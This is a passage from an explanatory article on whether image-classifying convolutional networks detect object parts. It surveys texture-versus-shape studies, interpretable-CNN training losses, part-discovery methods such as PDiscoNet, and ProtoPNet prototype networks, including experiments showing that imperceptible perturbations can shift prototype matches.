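Classification may still require parts, because an eye or a beak can fit into a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Eyes and legs gave BagNets much of their evidence for animals. Beaks gave them the evidence for flamingos, which made flamingos easy to confuse with storks. The BagNet results therefore count only against the need to detect how parts are arranged.

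Ordinary networks can use the arrangement of features, and Brendel and Bethge tested whether they do. They scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves which local features occur but not where. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognize. However, the algorithm matches statistics of a network's own hidden responses, so it preserves much of what VGG16 measures. It does not work for ResNets.

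Another test compared masking patches one at a time with masking them all together. If every patch contributes independently, as in a BagNet, the separate changes in the score add up to the combined change. For VGG16, this was nearly true of patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Distant patches interacted more strongly in deeper networks, so those networks are less like a BagNet.

### Cats with elephant skin

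In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks on images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories using style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another. One shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so a wrong answer on the mixed image could not be due to a failure to recognize the original cat.

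People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. When they chose either the shape category or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, which were common because many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

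GoogLeNet is InceptionV1, the network with the dog-head circuit. So a network can have filters that require a dog's snout to be on the correct side of its head and still classify most images of objects repainted with another texture by that texture. This is possible because repainting a dog removes the fur and probably damages the eyes that the head filters depend on.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its decisions followed shape 81% of the time. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches put the correct label in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of the repainted images when trained and tested on those. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to use larger shapes,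 but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original result. The researchers object that the "texture" in the mixed images includes pieces of outline and other local shapes, that it fills the background as well as the object, and that the icons may have nudged people towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the objection about the background. Removing the conflicting texture there substantially increased the preference for shape across 86 networks.

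Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 photographs, rather than using conflicting images, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the tiles, and weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with text.

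| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But by their own measures, smoothing the photographs left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

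The shuffled tiles are more informative about parts. In an image 224 pixels wide, a tile is about 75 pixels across in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The larger tile can hold much of a dog's face, while the smaller one can hold perhaps an eye and some fur. The ResNet-50 with basic training keeps most of its accuracy with the large tiles and loses most of it with the small ones. One would expect this of a network that needs intact pieces about the size of a part but is not much affected by where they are.

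However, the seams between tiles cause some of the damage. A 33-pixel window lies wholly inside one 37-pixel tile at only about 2% of positions, so even a BagNet, which ignores arrangement, would mostly process patches with a seam through them.

The two sides also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count an image of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the shape of a part as local shape. A network that recognised dogs by their eyes and noses, wherever these appeared, might seem to prefer texture in the first study and local shape in the second.

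### The same pieces in a different arrangement

A more direct way to test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts is to keep the parts and move them. Baker and Elder did this with silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder cut each silhouette in half across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. A bear altered this way still has all its parts, but its legs no longer fit its body. If a network classifies the altered bear as readily as the original, it is not using the overall arrangement.

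Baker and Elder state their verdict on the networks in their paper's title. Doshi and colleagues see two weaknesses in the method: flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

Their own test uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The researchers used an image generator to make 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

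ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right. The three BagNets got between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that clues at the joins between pieces are not enough to solve the task. A vision transformer trained on category labels scored 23.6%. Another of the same size, trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, though the two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. One version of DINOv2, which was trained without labels, scored 61.1%. The best networks came close to people's scores.

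Training on repainted images greatly increased the preference for shape over texture but hardly raised the anagram scores. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without learning much about arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues also looked at where DINOv2 combines the pieces. The score dropped sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers take information only from patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked only the nearby patches. In every layer of ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces were more alike than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces.

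ResNet-50 may use arrangement more in photographs than its low score on the anagrams suggests. The anagrams look like paintings in black on grey, unlike most of its training images. Every piece also has to fit two animals, so none can be an unmistakable trunk or snout. A photograph of a wolf usually contains a clear face, and filters such as those in the dog-head circuit may be sensitive to arrangement within the face, even if the network makes little use of where the face is relative to the legs and tail.

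### Several parts together or any one of them

Whether a network gains from a tail filter also depends on how it combines evidence. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) distinguish two ways in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. A compositional network adds up evidence from several parts, and its confidence falls gradually as parts disappear. A disjunctive network needs only a few parts, in any of several combinations, so it might identify a dog from the face alone, or from the legs and body without the face.

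Jiang and colleagues divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the original probability for the category when the other squares were blurred. Then they removed squares from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability. A large count indicates that confidence falls gradually. In the table, "distilled" means that the network also learned to imitate a convolutional network.

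| Network | Minimal sets per image | Squares per minimal set | Smaller sets keeping half |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (version C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

By this measure, older and newer ResNets are disjunctive, while most transformers are compositional. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, is also compositional, so convolution is not the cause. The main cause seems to be how the network rescales responses during training. When Jiang and colleagues gave a version of ConvNeXt batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses separately, the last count fell from 3,090 to 673. The same change to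 a version of Swin-T reduced it from 4,276 to 943. They suggest that rescaling each filter separately lets a few very strong responses dominate the decision.

The averages in the last column need caution, because a set of six squares has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, and ten such sets have about 620. ConvNeXt's average of 5,360 must depend heavily on images with much larger minimal sets, or on counting the same subset more than once. Jiang and colleagues also stress that these are overall trends, and that all the networks use similar features in many images.

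The squares are not parts, and the study did not check what they contained, but the distinction fits the example of the pugs and collies. If the face alone is enough for a confident answer, the loss on that photograph is already low, and a tail filter can hardly lower it further. The tail matters mainly when the face is hidden. A network that adds up evidence from the whole animal should be more likely to learn tail detectors as well, though nobody has counted them in the two kinds of network to check.

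### The "wet nose" objection

Robin K. Hill, a computer science lecturer at the University of Wyoming, argues in Communications of the ACM that the search for meaningful feature nodes is misguided. She asks why anyone would expect to find a node that stands for "wet nose", since a non-human system has no reason to divide dogs up the way we do. Past Western societies explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and we would be astonished to find those in a network. Hill adds that people may recognise dogs by the gait, the tilt of the head or the shape of the muzzle rather than by the features they list.

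Nothing in the loss refers to noses. Nobody would have listed the fingers in the tench photographs as a feature, or the nameless regions that some of AlexNet's decisive filters respond to.

The search may still be worthwhile, since filters for heads and wheels do form without part labels. Networks also tend to be best at detecting the parts that help recognition most, although part size explains much of that correlation. Hill also asks how we would find a "wet nose" node at all. We can mark the noses in a set of photographs and score every filter against them, but we may well find that no filter passes.

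People chose ImageNet's categories and labelled its photographs, which is also a reason to expect some overlap between the parts we distinguish and the features a network learns. Hill accepts that programs trained on text reproduce human distinctions, since people wrote the text, but she regards images as data from nature. The same reasoning applies to ImageNet's labels. The categories include about a hundred kinds of dog, which people tell apart partly by their faces, so detecting faces should help a network reproduce the labels.

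The same reasoning is weaker for a filter that detects only the nose. The nose is small and usually appears with the rest of the snout, so once a network has filters for snouts and faces, a separate nose filter would lower the loss very little. Hill could therefore be right about wet noses even though InceptionV1 has filters for dog heads.

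## Training rules that tie a filter or map to one part

Training a network only to classify images does little to give each part its own filter, but an extra term in the loss can encourage this. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) adds a term that pushes each filter in the highest layers towards detecting one part of one kind of object. Training uses only category labels, and nobody assigns parts to filters. Other methods leave the filters unconstrained and add a module that learns a fixed number of part maps, each showing where one part lies in the image, again using only category labels.

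### A template for every position

Let x be one filter's feature map for one image, after the rectifier. It is an n by n grid of values, none of them negative. For every position μ in the grid, Zhang and colleagues define a template T_μ, a grid of the same size that describes an ideal map for a part at μ. Its value at row i and column j is

tᵢⱼ = τ · max(1 − β‖[i, j] − μ‖₁/n, −1).

Here ‖[i, j] − μ‖₁ is the number of steps along rows and columns from [i, j] to μ. The constant β = 4 sets how quickly the template falls off, and τ = 0.5/n² sets its scale. Images without the part have an empty template, T⁻, whose values are all −τ.

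On a 4 by 4 grid, τ is 1/32. This is the template for a dog's head in row 2, column 2, in units of τ:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

To measure how well a map fits a template, the method multiplies the two grids value by value and adds up the products. If a filter's map has the value 160 at the head and 0 everywhere else, its fit with the head template is 160/32 = 5. Its fit is 0 with the templates for the four neighbouring positions and −5 with all the others, including the empty one.

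A second filter also responds to the head with 160, but to a leg in row 4, column 3, with 128. The leg lies where the head template is negative, so the fit drops to 5 − 4 = 1. The fit with the template for the leg's position is 4 − 5 = −1, and no other template fits this map well either.

### The filter loss

The loss for a filter f turns these fits into probabilities:

Loss_f = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log[p(x|T)/p(x)].

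This is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's maps and the templates, which measures how much a map reveals about which template applies. The first sum runs over all n² + 1 templates and the second over the filter's maps for the training images. The symbols have these meanings:

- p(T) is the probability of a template before anyone looks at the map. It is α/n² for each position and 1 − α for the empty template. Zhang and colleagues set α to n²/(1 + n²), which makes all the templates equally likely.
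- p(x|T) is exp(Σ xᵢⱼtᵢⱼ)/Z_T, so it grows quickly with the fit. Z_T is the sum of the same exponential over all the maps, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
- p(x) is Σ_T p(T)p(x|T), the average of p(x|T) over the templates.

If Z_T is the same for every template, the first filter's map gives the head template a probability of 97%. The second filter's map gives the head template 85% and the leg template 12%.

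Zhang and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus two entropies. One measures uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category, and the other measures uncertainty about where the part is. In the example, the position entropy is 0.16 for the filter with one peak and 0.54 for the filter that responds to both head and leg, so the second filter has the higher loss.

Each filter is assigned the category whose images produce its largest total response on average. During training, each map gets a target template. If the image belongs to the filter's category, the target is the template centred on the strongest response. Otherwise it is the empty template. Training tends to raise responses where the target is positive and lower them where it is negative, so the second filter's response to the leg should weaken. The ordinary classification loss applies at the same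 time.

### The mask

The network also multiplies each feature map by the template centred on its strongest response and replaces negative results with zero before passing the map to the next layer. In the example, this removes the leg and keeps only the head. On AlexNet's 13 by 13 maps, at most 25 of the 169 values would remain.

The network applies this mask to every image during both training and testing. It never uses the empty template as a mask, because the category of a new image is unknown.

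### Matching parts and staying in place

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG16. They applied the method to the top convolutional layer and to a new layer above it. They left out ResNets, whose skip connections add earlier responses to later ones and so mix the patterns of different filters in one map.

Most of the networks learned to tell images of one kind of animal from other images. The test images of animals came from PASCAL-Part, CUB-200-2011 and a set of 30 ImageNet animal categories with labeled heads and legs.

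The first test, part interpretability, adapts Network Dissection by computing the IoU for each image separately and counting a match when it exceeds 0.2. A filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best part. The parts are large, since "head" includes the eyes, ears and nose.

The same group also used the second test, location instability, for its explanatory graphs. For each filter and marked point, the test measures the distance from the filter's peak to the point in the 100 images with the strongest responses, and takes the standard deviation of those distances. The score is the average of these standard deviations over the marked points and the filters.

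These are the results on PASCAL-Part for networks that each recognised one kind of animal:

| Network | Part match, dogs | Part match, six animals | Location instability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.374 | 0.348 | 0.140 | 95.40 |
| AlexNet, modified | 0.571 | 0.654 | 0.088 | 93.93 |
| VGG16 | 0.534 | 0.495 | 0.139 | 98.66 |
| VGG16, modified | 0.900 | 0.770 | 0.096 | 95.39 |
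| VGG-M | 0.368 | 0.357 | 0.141 | 96.82 |
| VGG-M, modified | 0.669 | 0.708 | 0.088 | 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.275 | 0.257 | 0.139 | 97.74 |
| VGG-S, modified | 0.432 | 0.390 | 0.089 | 95.47 |

Part matches rose considerably, and the peaks became more stable. Instability is measured as a fraction of the image's diagonal. In an image 224 pixels square, VGG16's instability fell from about 44 pixels to 30. On the birds, it fell from 0.137 of the diagonal to 0.076.

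VGG16's accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points, which more than tripled its error rate, from 1.3% to 4.6%. But when a single network had to sort all six animals, the modified networks were more accurate, with VGG16 rising from 89.7% to 91.6% and VGG-M from 81.9% to 88.0%. The extra layer may account for some of this gain.

### How much comes from the loss

A longer account of the method, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), tests the mask without the filter loss. For VGG16 on PASCAL-Part, adding an ordinary layer reduced location instability from 0.139 to 0.125. Two layers with the mask but no filter loss reached 0.094, slightly better than the 0.096 of the full method. For the other three networks, the loss reduced instability by 0.002 at most. So nearly all of the top layer's gain in stability comes from the mask.

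The loss contributes more in the layer below. There it reduced VGG16's instability from 0.134 to 0.126 on PASCAL-Part, and from 0.136 to 0.118 on the 30 other animals. Before masking, 57% of the total response fell within the area that the mask would keep, compared with 37% in a network trained without the loss. The remaining 43% lay away from the filters' main peaks.

The mask may also inflate the part-match scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the modified filters after masking, which leaves only one compact region in each map, but measured the ordinary filters without a mask. Their published comparison has no part-match scores for the mask alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the loss.

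Zhang and colleagues also labelled the modified filters by hand. For dogs, 38.5% of the filters responded to the torso, 23.1% to legs, 17.3% to ears and 11.5% to eyes. The rest responded to the neck, or to the nose and mouth, and none was labelled "tail". For cats, 88.5% responded to the eyes or to the nose and mouth. The method can train a filter to respond to a single part, but it does not ensure that every part has a filter.

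### What the templates assume

A template has a single compact peak, which suits a head much better than a snake's body or a dog's four legs. A filter that responded to all four legs would be a good leg detector, but its map would have four peaks, and the loss would treat it like the filter that responded to both head and leg. The mask would then discard every leg too far from the strongest response. Zhang and colleagues assume that a pattern repeated across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part, and that each image contains only one object.

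The loss also ties each filter to one category, which makes the filters more selective. In one VGG16 trained with the loss, the average peak response was 949 on images of the filter's own category and 82 on others, compared with 41 and 13 without the loss. But a filter that detects both dog and cat tails would go against the rule. Zhang and colleagues assume that categories do not share parts, and they acknowledge that there may be too few filters when there are many categories. VGG16's top convolutional layer has 512 filters, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

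A stable position does not show that a filter detects a part, either. As with the explanatory graphs, a filter can score well just by peaking at about the same place in every picture. The measure also ignores direction, so a peak 30 pixels to the left of the head in one photograph and 30 pixels below it in another counts as perfectly stable relative to the head. Using several marked points makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

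Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in the measure because a filter can score well by detecting a region without a name, such as half a head. They also point out that the measure fails for animals whose parts move relative to one another, and they call evaluating filters an open problem.

### Part maps shared by all the categories

Three related methods learn a small set of part maps that all the categories share, rather than separate filters for each species, because birds of different species have the same parts. They add a module to a backbone, the pretrained network that supplies the features.

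At each position of the image, the backbone gives a vector z with the responses of all its filters. The module learns a vector pₖ for each part k and assigns the position to the parts according to how close z is to each pₖ:

aₖ = exp(−‖z − pₖ‖²)/Σₗ exp(−‖z − pₗ‖²).

The values for one position add up to 1, and the values of aₖ over all positions form the map of part k. If we multiply out the squares, ‖z‖² cancels, and aₖ depends only on 2z·pₖ − ‖pₖ‖². This is a weighted sum of the filters' responses minus a constant, so the part maps are built from concept directions.

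The module then pools the features under each map and classifies the image from the pooled vectors. One map could still cover the whole bird while the others cover the sky, so each method adds loss terms that describe the properties part maps should have.

Huang and Li (2020), in *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping*, add a training term based on whether each part is present in an image. They smooth the part's map slightly and take its highest value as the degree to which the part is present. The term favors a U-shaped distribution of these values across many images, with most of them near 0 (clearly absent) or 1 (clearly present).

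To compute the loss for a batch of N images, they sort the N values for part k in ascending order and compare each with the value that the desired distribution would give at that rank. If t₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th value and qᵢ is its target, the loss is

(1/N) Σ |log(t₍ᵢ₎ + ε) − log(qᵢ + ε)|,

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. For example, a part that should appear in half of the images has targets close to 0, 0, 1 and 1 in a batch of four. If its sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, training lowers the first two and raises the others. For birds, Huang and Li chose a distribution in which nearly every part is nearly always present.

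An attention step then gives each part a weight in the decision. With ResNet-101 as the backbone, the method classified 87.3% of the CUB-200-2011 test images correctly, compared with 87.7% for ResNet-101 alone. In a test on faces, removing the presence term increased the error in locating features such as the eyes from 8.4% to 12.3% of the distance between the eyes, but hardly changed accuracy.

The method failed more often on a collection of over 5,000 species of animals and plants. Huang and Li suspect that a single distribution cannot describe how often each part occurs in that collection.

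### Four terms in PDiscoNet

van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *PDiscoNet*, require less of presence but add three other terms. They also add a map for the background. With K parts, Aₖ for the map of part k and vₖ for its pooled vector, the terms are as follows.

- Presence: 1 − (1/K) Σ maxₖ, where maxₖ is the highest value of part k's smoothed map anywhere in the batch. One clear leg in the batch is enough, so photographs of birds with hidden legs do no harm.
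- Compactness: (1/K) Σ (σᵥ² + σₕ²), the vertical and horizontal variance of the positions that Aₖ covers. A map split equally between columns 2 and 8 has a horizontal variance of 9, while one split between columns 2 and 3 has a variance of 0.25.
- Distinctness: the sum of the cosines between vₖ and vₗ for every pair of different parts. This is high when two parts have similar features.
- Consistency: 1 − (1/K) Σ cos(Aₖ(I), R⁻¹Aₖ(R(I))). Here R shifts, rotates or resizes the image I, and R⁻¹ undoes the change on the resulting map. If the bird turns by 20 degrees, its head map should turn with it.

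Even with these terms, the network can still rely on the head and ignore the tail, so PDiscoNet drops whole part vectors at random during training. When the head's vector is dropped, the network has to identify the bird from the other parts.

In a test with eight parts, dropping 90% of the parts gave better maps than dropping 30%, but accuracy fell from 87.3% to 83.3%. The better maps fit the idea that networks ignore some parts because the task doesn't require them, though requiring every part to be sufficient by itself is too strict.

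### Scores on birds

Each bird in CUB-200-2011 has 15 marked points, and one way the papers use them is to calculate a keypoint error. They train a linear model to predict the points from the centres of the part maps, then report the average distance between the predicted and marked points as a percentage. This is a weak test of the maps, because the model can estimate where the tail is from the positions of the head and body, even without a map for the tail.

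The other two measures, normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI), compare groupings. Both are higher the more consistently marked points with the same name fall under the same map in every photograph and points with different names fall under different maps. A perfect match scores 100 on both, and chance agreement gives an ARI of about 0.

| Method | Parts | Keypoint error | NMI | ARI | Accuracy (%) |
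|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region grouping | 4 | 11.5 | 29.7 | 14.0 | 87.3 |
| Region grouping | 16 | 12.6 | 43.9 | 21.1 | 85.9 |
| PDiscoNet | 4 | 9.1 | 37.8 | 15.3 | 86.2 |
| PDiscoNet | 16 | 7.7 | 56.9 | 38.1 | 87.5 |
| PDiscoNet with DINOv2 | 4 | 7.7 | 52.6 | 26.7 | 88.6 |
| PDiscoNet with DINOv2 | 16 | 6.0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 4 | 7.4 | 58.1 | 25.1 | 89.1 |
| PDiscoFormer | 16 | 5.7 | 73.4 | 55.8 | 88.7 |

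PDiscoNet made much better use of extra parts than region grouping did. When van der Klis and colleagues gave region grouping 16 parts, its classifier used only two or three of them, and most of the other maps covered background.

PDiscoNet was also more accurate than a plain ResNet-101 trained in the same way, which scored 85.4%. But Huang and Li reached 87.7% with their own plain ResNet-101, so it is doubtful that learning the parts improves recognition, though it does not seem to do much harm.

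They also removed one component at a time from the version with 16 parts. NMI fell from 56.9 to 36.1 without distinctness, to 40.2 without consistency and to 46.4 without part dropout. It fell less without compactness (52.4) or presence (55.2).

The order changed on PartImageNet, which includes both animals and vehicles. With eight parts, removing the presence term lowered NMI the most, from 27.1 to 12.2. Snakes and cars have few parts in common, and van der Klis and colleagues suggest that without this term a single map can mark whole objects.

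### Parts that are not compact

The compactness term suits a beak, but a spread wing is large and a plant has many leaves. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, replace it with total variation, which adds up the changes between neighbouring values in the maps:

(1/HW) Σₖ Σᵢⱼ |∇aₖ,ᵢⱼ|.

H and W are the height and width of the map, and ∇aₖ,ᵢⱼ is the change in part k's map at position [i, j]. Along a strip, a small part with values 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and a large part with values 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 each have two changes. Two separate pieces, as in 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, have four changes however far apart they are. The term therefore favours a few connected regions without requiring them to be small or close together.

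Other terms push each position towards a single part and require some background in every image, preferably near the edges. The method also adds random noise to the assignments.

Aniraj and colleagues replaced the ResNet backbone with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and kept most of it fixed. They also tested PDiscoNet with the new backbone to separate the backbone's effect from that of their new training terms. With 16 parts, the backbone raised NMI from 56.9 to 68.6, and the new terms raised it to 73.4. The new terms had a larger effect on ARI than the backbone did.

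PDiscoFormer reports that its new terms work best with a pretrained transformer, so its scores are limited evidence about what convolutional networks can learn.

Classification accuracy is not enough to judge the part maps. PDiscoNet with DINOv2 and eight parts classified 97.4% of flower photographs correctly, but its part maps together matched the flowers' outlines with an average IoU of only 0.13. PDiscoFormer reached 99.6% accuracy with an IoU of 0.70.

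### What a discovered part stands for

A part map can be consistent without matching a part that people would name. When trained with four parts, PDiscoFormer covered a bird's beak and legs with the same map. Huang and Li's method also grouped beaks with legs, and wings with tails.

Using more maps can separate such pairs, but it can also divide one part into several. With 16 maps, PDiscoFormer distinguished regions of the wing. On flowers, two maps roughly separated the petals from the green base, while more maps tended to split the flower too finely. The researcher must choose the number of maps in advance.

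The maps are also a less reliable guide to the decision than they seem. Van der Klis and colleagues warn that features under one map can carry information from neighbouring parts or the background, because each feature has a large receptive field. A score that appears to come from the tail may depend partly on the bird's back. Transformers have the same problem, since each patch's vector already includes information from other patches.

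## Prototype networks that classify by comparing image patches

Even if a part map marks a bird's tail accurately, the category score may depend on something else. Prototype networks reduce this uncertainty by calculating the score from comparisons with examples. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. To identify a bird, ProtoPNet compares patches of the photograph with patches from its training photographs, such as the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and adds up the similarities.

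Each of these examples is a prototype, a learned vector that the network compares with every region of a new image. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities, so the network almost certainly uses its prototypes, but it is less certain that a prototype represents a part.

### From a photograph to a score

ProtoPNet takes the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet, such as VGG16 or ResNet-34, and adds two layers of 1 by 1 filters. For a photograph 224 pixels square, these layers produce a 7 by 7 grid with a vector z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. The network also has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011. Each prototype p is a vector of the same length as z.

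The network then classifies the photograph in four steps.

1. It computes the squared distance ‖z − p‖² from each of the 49 patches to each prototype.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, log[(‖z − p‖² + 1)/(‖z − p‖² + ε)]. The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches.
4. For each species, it multiplies these similarities by a set of weights and adds them up. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

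As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two species, each with a head prototype and a wing prototype, and ε is 0.0001. The photograph shows a woodpecker.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Woodpecker wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Sparrow head | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Sparrow wing | 0.25 | 1.61 |

At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. The woodpecker's score is 3.93 + 2.40 − 0.5 × (1.10 + 1.61) = 4.97, and the sparrow's is −0.45. These scores give the woodpecker a probability of 99.6%. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had similarities of 6.499 to a head prototype and 4.392 to a wing prototype of that species.

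### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training uses only species labels and has three stages. In the first, the network learns the prototypes and the convolutional layers together while the final weights stay fixed. Two costs supplement the usual classification loss:

- The cluster cost is the squared distance between the closest pairing of a patch in the photograph with a prototype of the correct species, averaged over the training photographs. In the example it is 0.02.
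- The separation cost is minus the squared distance for the closest pairing with a prototype of any other species, averaged in the same way. In the example it is −0.25.

Lowering both costs moves the woodpecker's patches closer to woodpecker prototypes and further from sparrow prototypes. Neither cost refers to parts. The cluster cost counts only the closest pairing, so a good match on the head makes it small even if the other nine prototypes match poorly. The two costs also don't prevent several prototypes from representing the head. In one published example, the three prototypes closest to a photograph of a cardinal were all heads, and the three closest to a Florida jay were all wings.

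In the second stage, projection, the network replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from the training photographs of its species. Each prototype is then the vector of a real patch, which a user can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection does not change a sufficiently confident prediction as long as the prototypes move only a little.

The last stage of training changes only the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the species it does not belong to from −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning by elimination, such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker". With those weights at zero, the scores in the example become 6.32 and 2.71, and the woodpecker still has a probability of 97%.

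### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks built on the same backbones and trained on the same cropped photographs from CUB. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
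| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network with both VGG backbones and less accurate with the other four, by up to 3.5 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the explanation then involves 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. On uncropped photographs, three single networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and combining them raised accuracy to 80.8%.

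### Patches that match only for the network

The explanation "this looks like that" assumes that patches with similar vectors also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that patches with similar vectors can look different to people, and that patches can also look alike but have dissimilar vectors. Of the ProtoPNets they trained, the one with ResNet-34 reached 79.6% accuracy, close to the published figure.

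In their first experiment, they started with a correctly classified image of a bird whose head matched a head prototype. They then altered the pixels in two places to raise the prototype's similarity to the bird's stomach and lower its similarity to the head. Each pixel changed by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for people to notice. The network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher similarity than in the original match.

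To see how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five most similar prototypes to another patch. At least one of the five moved in 93.0% of the photographs with ResNet-34 and in 99.5% with ResNet-18.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to fix this with adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training photographs. It reduced the success rates to 27.0% and 34.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34 and from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18. This is a large loss of accuracy for protection against noise that ordinary photographs do not contain.

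The second experiment is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. The ResNet-34 version scored 82.1% when they compressed the test photographs of the same species, but only 46.1% on the original test photographs. On the originals, its prototypes often had much lower similarities to patches that looked almost the same to people.

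Learning the compression marks helped the network classify the birds, since they narrowed the choice to half of the species. But the explanation still showed a bird's head next to a similar-looking head, so a reader could not have known from it that compression mattered.

Compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, made the similarities much steadier but did not completely solve the problem. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on uncompressed photographs fell only about two points, to 77.7%, with ResNet-34, and hardly changed or rose slightly with the other two backbones.

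### What lies outside the box

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. The similarity can also depend on pixels outside the box because, as with part maps, each vector's receptive field extends well beyond it. With VGG16, the receptive field is 212 pixels across in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

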